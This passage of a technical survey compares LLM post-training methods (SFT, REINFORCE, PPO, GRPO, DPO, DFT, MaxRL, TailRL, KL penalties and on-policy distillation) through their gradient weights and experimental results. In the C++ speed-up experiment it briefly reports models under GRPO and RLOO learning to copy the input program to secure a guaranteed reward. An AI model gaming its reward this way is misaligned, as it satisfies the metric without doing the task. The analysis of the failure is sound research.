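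In practice, most algorithms subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A baseline of 0.45 gives correct replies a weight of 0.55 and incorrect ones a weight of −0.45. Without it, sampling the incorrect reply A would cause no update. A well-chosen baseline lets every sample contribute to the update and usually makes the estimate less noisy.

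### The same form with different weights

Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, wrote the common form at the level of tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} GC(x, y, t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the samples, $T$ is the length of the response and $GC$, the gradient coefficient, is the weight. The last column of the table gives the weights on the toy prompt, using exact averages for the baselines.

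| Method | Responses come from | Weight | Correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The demonstrators | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Rejection sampling | The SFT model or, in the online version, the current model | 1 if correct, 0 if not | 1, 0 |
| REINFORCE | The current model | Reward minus a baseline | 0.55, −0.45 |
| PPO | A recent copy of the model | Advantage times a probability ratio, or 0 after clipping | 0.55, −0.45 |
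| GRPO | A recent copy of the model, in groups | As in PPO, with the advantage taken from the group | 1.11, −0.90 |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so the model comes to differ from the copy that generated them. Weighting by the ratio $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ corrects for this difference. Clipping sets the gradient to zero once the ratio has moved too far from 1 in the direction the update pushes it. The advantage measures how much better a response did than expected, and PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO needs no such network, because it subtracts the average reward for a group of responses to the same prompt from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

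DPO also fits the form, with a positive coefficient for the preferred response and a negative one for the other.

The factor $1/T$ also affects the weights, so a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token response. With samples from the current model, dividing by length amounts to replacing the reward with the reward per token, which favours the shorter of two correct responses. If a baseline makes the weights of incorrect responses negative, dividing by length also favours the longer of two incorrect responses.

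Shao and colleagues used the form to compare methods on a mathematics model with 1.3 billion parameters. Online rejection sampling did about as well as the offline version early in training and clearly better later, when the model had moved away from the SFT model. GRPO did better still, which they attribute to coefficients that vary with the reward and penalise bad responses. But GRPO's rewards came from a learned model, while rejection sampling selected responses by checking their answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the coefficients.

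### A four-part estimator and a hybrid algorithm

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, divide the update into four parts:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}} \cdot \frac{1}{q(y)} \cdot \hat{A}(y) \cdot \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$$

The mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for samples that the algorithm clips and 1 for all others. The advantage $\hat{A}$ comes from the reward, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is the same for every method. The denominator $q$ is called the reference policy, but it is unrelated to the reference model of the KL penalty. For SFT and REINFORCE, $q$ is the current model, which turns $\nabla \pi_\theta / q$ into $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. For PPO and GRPO, $q$ is the older copy of the model that generated the responses. Some methods that learn from another model's solutions set $q = 1$ because the probabilities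 that model assigned to them are unknown. The weight on $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is then $\pi_\theta \hat{A}$, so solutions with low probability under the current model have little effect on the update.

Lv and colleagues derive the estimator from an objective that they consider common to all these methods:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \mu\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

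where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. The gradient of the first term is the policy gradient, and the gradient of the second is the SFT gradient. The two can certainly be added, but SFT alone follows only the second term and REINFORCE only the first, and the results differ. On the toy prompt, the SFT optimum writes A 10% of the time. The reward term alone drives A to zero and accepts any mixture of B and C. The sum with $\mu = 1$ has its optimum at 5% A, 74% B and 21% C. "Common objective" therefore describes a sum that a developer can choose to maximise, rather than something that SFT and reinforcement learning were both maximising already.

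The framework led to Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which chooses between the two terms for each question. The model attempts the question eight times. If its success rate is at or below a threshold, HPT uses SFT on a demonstrated solution. Otherwise, it uses reinforcement learning on the eight attempts. The threshold was zero for the Qwen models and two in eight for the Llama model. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. LUFFY is an earlier method that also combines demonstrations with the model's own attempts.

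| Base model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | LUFFY | HPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.3 | 44.5 | 43.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6 | 36.9 | 34.0 | – | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 5.9 | 9.6 | – | 13.2 | 18.2 |

On 500 problems from one of these benchmarks, the larger Qwen model solved 58 with HPT but not GRPO, and 15 with GRPO but not HPT. HPT also had the highest coverage when the model could make up to 1,024 attempts.

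Lv and colleagues chose this switching rule because it worked; it does not follow from the estimator. When all eight attempts fail, they have the same reward, so the advantages that weight them are all zero and GRPO provides no training signal. The rule may work because HPT uses demonstrations on those questions. For the Llama model, HPT also uses them when only one or two attempts succeed.

### SFT as a policy gradient with an implicit reward

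The policy gradient can also describe SFT. For a single demonstrated response $y^*$,

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

because the model's probability of sampling $y^*$ cancels the denominator. SFT is then a policy gradient in which a response earns nothing unless it matches the demonstration, and a match earns one over the model's probability. On the toy prompt, this implicit reward is 3.3 for a demonstration of B, 6.7 for C and 20 for D.

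Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this reward explains why SFT often generalises worse than reinforcement learning. It is largest for the responses the model finds least likely, so training concentrates on fitting rare demonstrations exactly. Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. The program treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient:

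$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the part held constant.

They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with SFT and to 31.6% with DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered that model's accuracy from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%. DFT's advantage over SFT was much smaller for Llama-3.2-3B, which reached 3.2% with SFT and 4.7% with DFT.

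DFT's results are stronger than the explanation given for them. An implicit reward of 20 does not produce a huge step, because the model would sample D only once in 20 tries. In the toy model, an SFT step on a demonstration of D raises D's score by 0.95, and a step on a demonstration of B raises B's by 0.70. DFT reduces these increases to 0.05 and 0.21. DFT therefore learns mostly from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This helps if the model already has the skill and the unlikely tokens are incidental wording. Consistent with this, the gains over SFT were largest for models with extensive mathematical training.

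DFT also changes the objective from the log-probability of the demonstrated token to the probability itself, since $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$. With the ten toy demonstrations, the SFT optimum matches their proportions, while the DFT optimum puts all its probability on B, the most common demonstration. A narrower distribution can by itself raise accuracy when the evaluation samples responses from the model's full distribution, as this one did.

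### When the update is the gradient of a likelihood

Suppose responses come from a distribution $q$ and have non-negative weights $w(y)$, which stay fixed during the step. The expected update is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[w(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = W\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right], \qquad \mu(y) = \frac{q(y)\, w(y)}{W}$$

where $W$ is the average weight. This is an SFT step towards the target $\mu$, multiplied by $W$. So an update with non-negative weights is always a likelihood fit for one step, and $W$ determines how much each prompt counts. If the target changes before the next step, though, the steps may not belong to any single objective.

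Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that for rewards of 0 or 1 there is such an objective. Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the model succeeds on prompt $x$. The gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \frac{1}{p_\theta} \sum_{y:\, r(y)=1} \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid r(y) = 1\right]$$

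The right-hand side is the average SFT gradient over the model's own successful responses. Maximising $\log p_\theta$ by gradient steps is therefore equivalent to fitting the success-conditioned distribution by maximum likelihood, with that distribution recomputed from the current model at every step. This method is called MaxRL.

The ratio of the success-conditioned probability to the model's probability is $1/p$ for every successful response, so the forward KL from that target to the model is $-\log p$. For the toy base model, this is $-\log 0.45 = 0.799$. The target moves as the model changes, which affects long runs ("What changes when the model produces its own training data"). But this movement does not alter the gradient at the current step, so the steps follow the gradient of one fixed function of $\theta$.

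In the toy model, the MaxRL gradient for each score is the success-conditioned probability minus the model's probability, which gives −0.50 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.18 for C and −0.05 for D. These are the REINFORCE values divided by the success probability, 0.45. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises that probability to 0.64.

Whether $\log p$ can be called a log-likelihood depends on the task. Tajwar and colleagues treat the final answer as the observed data and the reasoning as a hidden variable. When a problem has one correct answer, $p$ is the total probability of all the reasoning that leads to it, and $\log p$ is an ordinary log-likelihood. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) object that this interpretation fails when several answers are correct. If B and C are both correct, $\log p$ is the log-probability of giving either one,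 and it does not determine how often the model should give each.

### Estimating the gradient from a few samples

The logarithm has an expansion in the probability of failure:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, which is one minus pass@k. Therefore

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}k$$

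Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1. For the toy model, the first term of the expansion of $\log p$ is −0.55. The first two terms sum to −0.70, the first four to −0.78, and the full series to −0.80.

A training program samples $N$ responses to a prompt, of which $K$ succeed. REINFORCE without a baseline adds up the gradients of the successes and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by $K$, and makes no update if $K$ is zero. When at least one response succeeds, the successes are independent draws from the success-conditioned distribution, so their average gradient is $\nabla \log p$ in expectation. At least one succeeds with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, so the expected update is

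$$\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right) \nabla_\theta \log p$$

This is exactly the gradient of the expansion cut off after $N$ terms. With one sample it equals $p\, \nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the REINFORCE gradient. More samples make the REINFORCE estimate less noisy without changing its objective, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the likelihood. The practical version also subtracts a baseline, giving each response the weight $(r - \hat{p})/\hat{p}$, where $\hat{p} = K/N$. This version corresponds to cutting off the expansion after $N - 1$ terms.

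Two procedures called rejection sampling also differ in their divisor. One pools the correct responses from all prompts and weights them equally, so each prompt counts in proportion to how often the model solved it, as in REINFORCE. The other, which Davis and Recht assume, first averages over the correct responses to each prompt, which makes the objective approximately $\log p$.

### How the objectives divide training between prompts

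On a single prompt with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected updates of REINFORCE, GRPO and MaxRL point in the same direction and differ only in length. The difference matters when different prompts produce conflicting updates to the same parameters. Song and colleagues describe it as a difference in the effective prompt distribution, meaning that the methods share a target, the current model's successes, but weight the prompts differently.

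Consider one prompt with a success probability of 0.9 and another with 0.1. The REINFORCE gradient is $p\, \nabla \log p$, so it counts the easier prompt nine times as much. MaxRL counts the two equally, given enough samples. Dividing by the standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as GRPO does, gives a weight of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For this pair the ratio is again nine to one, but the weights differ elsewhere:

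| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO, exact averages | MaxRL, 16 samples | MaxRL, unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 1 |

GRPO gives far more weight than either of the others to prompts that the model almost always solves. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the loss of coverage under GRPO when a dataset contains many easy problems, but they did not test it.

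In this idealised form, REINFORCE maximises $p$, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ and MaxRL maximises $\log p$, all of which increase with $p$. Davis and Recht point out that a sufficiently expressive model maximises all three by always answering every prompt correctly. They see no general reason to prefer one to another, and compare the choice to choosing among standard classification losses, where the best option varies by task.

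Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, also doubts that maximum likelihood is always the best objective. He studies a family of objectives that multiply $\nabla p$ by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma = 1$ gives maximum likelihood. A larger $\gamma$ gives hard prompts more weight but also adds noise. For example, if only one of 16 responses succeeds, REINFORCE multiplies that response's gradient by 1/16, whereas MaxRL gives it the same total weight as the average of 16 successes, even though it comes from a single sample. In his analysis, the best $\gamma$ depends on this noise, the metric the developer cares about and how readily each prompt's success rate responds to training.

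MaxRL also restores the factor that Wu and colleagues remove. For a prompt with a single correct response, SFT and MaxRL both maximise $\log \pi(y^*)$, while DFT (for a one-token response) and REINFORCE both maximise $\pi(y^*)$. Both papers report gains, although they change the objective in opposite directions. A likely reason is that an improbable token in a demonstration may be a quirk of someone else's wording, whereas a rare success in MaxRL is the model's own text and has passed a check.

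### What MaxRL changed in experiments

Tajwar and colleagues first tested the method on image classification, where the exact likelihood is available. A classifier that started with a low success rate made little progress under REINFORCE, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary cross-entropy training.

Next, they trained a model with about three million parameters to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128. RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that takes its baseline from the other samples. With 16 samples, MaxRL also did better than GRPO with 128. To test training on scarce data, they made 50 passes over a fixed set of school mathematics problems with a model of 360 million parameters. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about ten passes. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook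 them after about 30 passes, and it lost much less coverage.

The largest runs used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 samples per problem. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on pass@1 on four benchmarks. Its coverage was higher than that of both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

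Those last runs used GRPO as the baseline, so they do not compare $\log p$ with $p$ directly. Song and colleagues made that comparison with a 0.76-billion-parameter model in six settings, all of which mixed some midtraining text into reinforcement learning ("Experiments that remove the boundaries between stages"). MaxRL had higher mathematical coverage over 32 attempts in all six settings, by 1.5 to 4.1 percentage points, but REINFORCE had higher pass@1 in four. This pattern is plausible because REINFORCE maximises pass@1. The evidence for MaxRL is therefore stronger on coverage than on single attempts.

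### Rewards between 0 and 1

Many tasks give partial credit, and then "success" has no single definition. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, define one event for every threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, namely that the reward exceeds $\tau$. The expected reward is the average probability of these events. Their method, TailRL, maximises the average log-probability instead:

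$$J_{\text{TailRL}}(\theta) = \int_0^1 \log \Pr_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big(r(y) > \tau\big)\, d\tau$$

The gradient of each event's log-probability has the factor $1/\Pr(r > \tau)$, so high thresholds that the model rarely exceeds get more weight. If every reward is 0 or 1, all the events are the same and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

Suppose reply B now earns 0.5 instead of 1. For thresholds below 0.5, both B and C succeed, and the success-conditioned distribution is 2/3 B and 1/3 C. Above 0.5, only C succeeds. The TailRL target averages the two distributions, which gives 1/3 B and 2/3 C. The REINFORCE target is proportional to $\pi(y)\, r(y)$, so B and C get half each.

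*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) instead reduces graded rewards to binary ones. It treats a reward of 0.5 as a 50% chance of success and draws a success or failure label once for each response. The expected reward stays the same, and conditioning on success gives the same half-and-half target as REINFORCE.

With $N$ samples, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each reward threshold equally among the responses that exceed it. If four responses have rewards 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the top three share the credit for thresholds below 0.5, and the best response alone receives the credit for thresholds above it. The weights are 0, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, so the best response counts four times as much as each middle one, versus twice as much under REINFORCE. The gradient has an expansion like that of MaxRL, with the expected best reward among $k$ attempts in place of pass@k.

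The following table lists the targets and prompt weights, where $\rho(x)$ is the original prompt distribution. Song and colleagues derived them assuming that samples come from the current model and that averages are exact.

| Method | Rewards | Target | Effective prompt distribution, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 or 1 | The model's successes | $\rho(x)$ |
| REINFORCE | 0 or 1 | The model's successes | $\rho(x)\, p(x)$ |
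| Reward divided by its standard deviation | 0 or 1 | The model's successes | $\rho(x)\sqrt{p(x)/(1-p(x))}$ |
| REINFORCE | 0 to 1 | Responses in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ | $\rho(x)\, \mathbb{E}[r]$ |
| TailRL | 0 to 1 | Average over $\tau$ of the responses with $r > \tau$ | $\rho(x)$ |

In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' experiments, TailRL helped most when good responses were possible but rare. On mazes, it learned from starting models that found a shortest path only 0.01% of the time, where GRPO and RLOO failed. With better starting models, the methods did about equally well. On a task where a model has to click the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL did as well in 4 attempts as the RLOO model did in 1,024.

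The last task was to make C++ programs faster. An incorrect program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed relative to the original, which could exceed 1. Before training, only 2.1% of the model's programs were both correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy the input program, which reliably gives a reward of 1. With TailRL, it made more errors but reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original. Copying was therefore a poor solution even in terms of average reward, which GRPO and RLOO were meant to maximise. They failed because they lost the rare good responses early in training, not because copying maximises their objective.

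### What does not fit

Negative weights are the most common obstacle, because no target distribution has negative probabilities. When the samples come from the current model and rewards have a lower bound, adding a large enough constant to every reward removes the negative weights without changing the expected REINFORCE step. But this makes the target partly arbitrary, because it depends on the constant. Adding 1 to every reward in the toy example gives weights of 1 for A and D and 2 for B and C. The combined probability of A and D under the corresponding target is 38%, although the expected step is unchanged. The target for one step therefore does not identify what a long run of reinforcement learning maximises.

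If the samples come from an older copy of the model and the algorithm doesn't correct for this, subtracting a baseline changes the expected step. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over the samples is no longer zero, and a positive baseline pushes the model further from the older copy, whatever the rewards. A loss with negative weights can also lack a minimum. For a response with weight −1, the loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y)$, which falls without limit as the response's probability approaches zero. Repeated steps on the same batch can therefore badly damage the model.

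Clipping limits that damage, but it makes the weights depend on the parameters being trained, so the steps on a batch no longer fit one fixed target distribution. For example, if PPO clips the ratio at 1.2, a sample of B with a positive advantage contributes until the model's probability of B has risen from 0.30 to 0.36, and then its weight becomes zero. In practice, PPO and GRPO apply the ratio and the clipping to individual tokens rather than whole responses.

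Learned rewards with no lower bound are a problem because adding a constant cannot make all of them non-negative. TailRL also needs a known range for its thresholds. The exponential weights $e^{r/\beta}$ are positive for any reward, but they lead to the tilted target of RLHF, which is a different objective from expected reward.

Replacing the reward $r$ with $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ includes the KL penalty of RLHF in the weight. This new reward changes with the model and can be negative. Although the gradient can be written with log-probabilities, the objective is still a reverse KL to the tilted target, not a forward KL.

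The penalty in *DeepSeekMath* shows how easily the common form can hide such a difference. It adds $\beta\,(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to the GRPO coefficient, as part of an estimate of the reverse KL. In the toy case, where each reply is a single action, averaging this term over the model's samples gives

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

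The right-hand side is an SFT step on responses from the reference model, and this step reduces the forward KL. An estimator can therefore give the right value for a divergence while following its gradient, computed in this way, reduces a different one.

Some evidence also suggests that methods with this common form have different effects on a model's internals. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each with about seven billion parameters, before and after this kind of training, estimating how much each internal connection contributed to the output on mathematics problems. In the three pairs trained with PPO or GRPO, the connections generally became stronger and their pattern more varied. In the pair trained with DPO, the changes were weak or inconsistent.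 But only one pair used DPO, and it had a different base model, so the difference may not be due to the algorithm.

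## What changes when the model produces its own training data

The target of SFT stays fixed during training, while the success-conditioned target of reinforcement learning can change with every update. Huang and colleagues call training algorithms iterative if their target depends on the current model, and classify pre-training, SFT and distillation from a frozen teacher as non-iterative.

A model can also generate its own training data while the target stays fixed. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the responses, but the target is still the teacher's distribution. The target is also fixed in RLHF with a KL penalty, as long as the reward model and the reference model do not change.

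### An ideal step leaves the target alone

For one prompt, Huang and colleagues define the ideal update as the distribution $q$ that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model, $\mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q)$. The solution has the form given earlier for a forward KL penalty, $q^*(y) = \beta\, \pi_\theta(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. The update therefore multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. On the toy prompt with $\beta = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1.67, and the update multiplies the probabilities of B and C by 1.49 and those of A and D by 0.60. The success rate rises from 45% to 67%, and B stays twice as likely as C, as it does in the tilted target of RLHF.

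Real training changes parameters instead of setting probabilities directly. In the toy model with one score per reply, the policy gradient for B is twice that for C, so one step with a learning rate of 1 raises the ratio of B to C from 2.00 to 2.17. After many small steps, B is about 4.7 times as likely as C by the time the success rate reaches 90%, and C's share tends to zero if training continues. MaxRL follows the same path on a single prompt because only the length of its steps differs. These figures use exact averages, without sampling noise.

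Huang and colleagues concentrate on noise, which they attribute to the finite number of samples, the optimiser's approximations and the limited precision of the parameters.

### How sampling noise lowers entropy

The argument starts from self-distillation, in which the model samples responses and then trains on all of them as if they were demonstrations. This amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every response and no baseline. The expected value of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples is zero, so a step leaves the parameters unchanged on average, though any single sample still moves them. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 1 from the toy base model, which has an entropy of 1.14 nats.

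| Sampled reply | Chance of sampling it | Entropy after raising its score | Entropy after lowering its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.32 | 0.99 |
| Average | | 1.04 | 1.07 |

Training on a rare reply raises the entropy, but the average over all four replies falls from 1.14 to 1.04. The theorem behind this requires the entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along every update the model might make from its current position. Concave means that the curve bends downwards, so a random move in either direction loses more on one side than it gains on the other. Under that condition,

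$$\mathbb{E}\left[H(\pi_{k+1})\right] \leq H(\pi_k)$$

and if the curve strictly bends downwards, any noise in the update makes the inequality strict. The guaranteed loss grows with the square of the learning rate and shrinks in proportion to the batch size. Because the next batch comes from the changed model, nothing pulls the entropy back, and the losses accumulate.

With only two replies and one score for each, the condition holds only while the more common reply has a probability below about 82%. Above that, small noisy steps raise the entropy on average. The theorem therefore explains how a varied model starts to lose variety, but it does not prove that the model collapses completely.

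A familiar explanation of entropy loss is that common responses are sampled more often, so training makes them more common still. If that were the only cause, giving every response a reward of −1 should raise the entropy, since common responses would be penalized most. Under the noise argument, entropy should still fall, because the average gradient is still zero and its variance is the same. In the last column of the table, the entropy rises slightly half the time and falls further the other half.

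Huang and colleagues ran both versions with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Entropy fluctuated from step to step in both versions but declined over the run. The drops were especially sharp in the reversed version, as expected from the argument.

In actual reinforcement learning, the average gradient is not zero, but the gradient estimates contain the same kind of noise. Baselines reduce this noise, so they can be used to test its effect. Huang and colleagues found that training with advantage estimates that use baselines slowed the loss of entropy, while the reward on the training set ended at a similar level. They saw the same benefit in a model with 360 million parameters. Noise therefore plausibly contributes to the loss of variety, alongside the effect of exact gradients in the toy model.

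### A KL penalty on the correct responses only

Lower entropy is not always a loss. If $p$ is the success rate, and $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the model's distributions over correct and incorrect responses, the total entropy splits into three parts:

$$H(\pi) = h(p) + p\, H(\pi^+) + (1-p)\, H(\pi^-)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of the outcome, right or wrong. For the toy base model, this is $0.69 + 0.45 \times 0.64 + 0.55 \times 0.30 = 1.14$. In the language models that Huang and colleagues trained, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Total entropy then falls as accuracy rises, even if the correct responses stay as varied as before.

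An ordinary KL penalty resists the rise in accuracy as well as the loss of variety. Conditional KL regularisation (CKL) penalises only changes among the correct responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta^+ \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^+)$$

For any positive $\beta$, the optimal model on the toy prompt always succeeds and writes B twice as often as C. With an ordinary penalty, the optimum approaches this model only as $\beta$ goes to zero, where the penalty no longer has any effect.

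To estimate the penalty, the training program computes the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each correct response in a group and subtracts the average of these log-ratios. Suppose training has doubled the probabilities of B and C, to 0.60 and 0.30. Both log-ratios are 0.69, so the penalty is zero. If the probabilities are instead 0.72 and 0.18, the log-ratios are 0.88 and 0.18. In a group with four Bs and one C, the average is 0.74. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty lowers the reward of each B by 0.14 and raises the reward of C by 0.55.

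Huang and colleagues tested CKL by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Over 20 passes through the data, CKL with a coefficient of 1 preserved the distribution of correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. Without any penalty, the model was more accurate on test problems similar to the training set, but its performance collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder set. CKL generalised better than an ordinary penalty of similar strength. CKL did not preserve the distribution perfectly, because all responses depend on the same model parameters, so an update on one response changes the probabilities of others.

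*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same idea with a closely related penalty. At comparable accuracy, the penalty kept more of the correct modes within 64 samples than entropy bonuses or ordinary KL penalties in either direction, averaged over five random seeds.

### On-policy distillation near the teacher and far from it

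To reduce the reverse KL to the teacher, on-policy distillation weights each of the student's responses by the logarithm of a probability ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The usual argument for on-policy distillation is that a student trained only on the teacher's text never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues point out that the method has a weakness too, because the teacher may predict poorly after text it would never have written. It is hard to say which problem matters more, so they compare how noisy the gradient estimates are in ordinary and on-policy distillation.

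When the student equals the teacher, every weight in the formula is $\log 1 = 0$, so on-policy distillation makes no update, regardless of which text it samples. Ordinary distillation on sampled text can still make an update in this case. By continuity, the on-policy estimate is also less noisy than the ordinary one when the student is close to the teacher.

When the model is far from the teacher, the order can reverse, so that the on-policy estimate has the higher variance. The toy base model writes A half the time. The on-policy weight on A is −3.9 if the teacher gives A a probability of 0.01, and −13.1 if the teacher gives it one in a million. The variance of the estimate grows with the square of such weights, without limit, whereas ordinary distillation gives every sample a weight of 1. The average on-policy gradient generally grows too, so the higher variance does not show that the noise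 outweighs the signal.

Huang and colleagues then ran both methods with near and distant teachers. They made the near teachers by training the student's base model with GRPO for 50, 100 or 200 steps. The distant teacher was JustRL, a strong 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Student | Teacher | Student before | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
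|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GRPO, 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | JustRL | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

On-policy distillation did slightly better with each near teacher, but with the distant teacher it ruined one of the two students. The differences in the first three rows are small, and each comes from a single run. The students also outscored the near teachers, which the theory doesn't explain, because both methods aim only to match the teacher. The result in the last row is much clearer. It favours starting with ordinary distillation and switching to the on-policy version once the student is close to the teacher, as some developers already do.

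### Separating the direction of KL from the source of the text

*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to explain why ordinary and on-policy distillation differ in both the direction of KL and the source of the text. The forward KL between whole responses is a sum of forward KLs between next-token distributions, averaged over partial responses written by the teacher. The reverse KL is a sum of reverse KLs, averaged over partial responses written by the student. At the level of single tokens, a developer can combine either direction with either source.

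Zhao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on mathematics in all four ways. The table gives the results on 500 competition problems. The teacher had four billion parameters, and responses were limited to 4,096 tokens in training and 8,192 in testing.

| Text so far comes from | KL | One attempt correct | At least one of three correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
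| Teacher | Forward | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |
| Student | Forward | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

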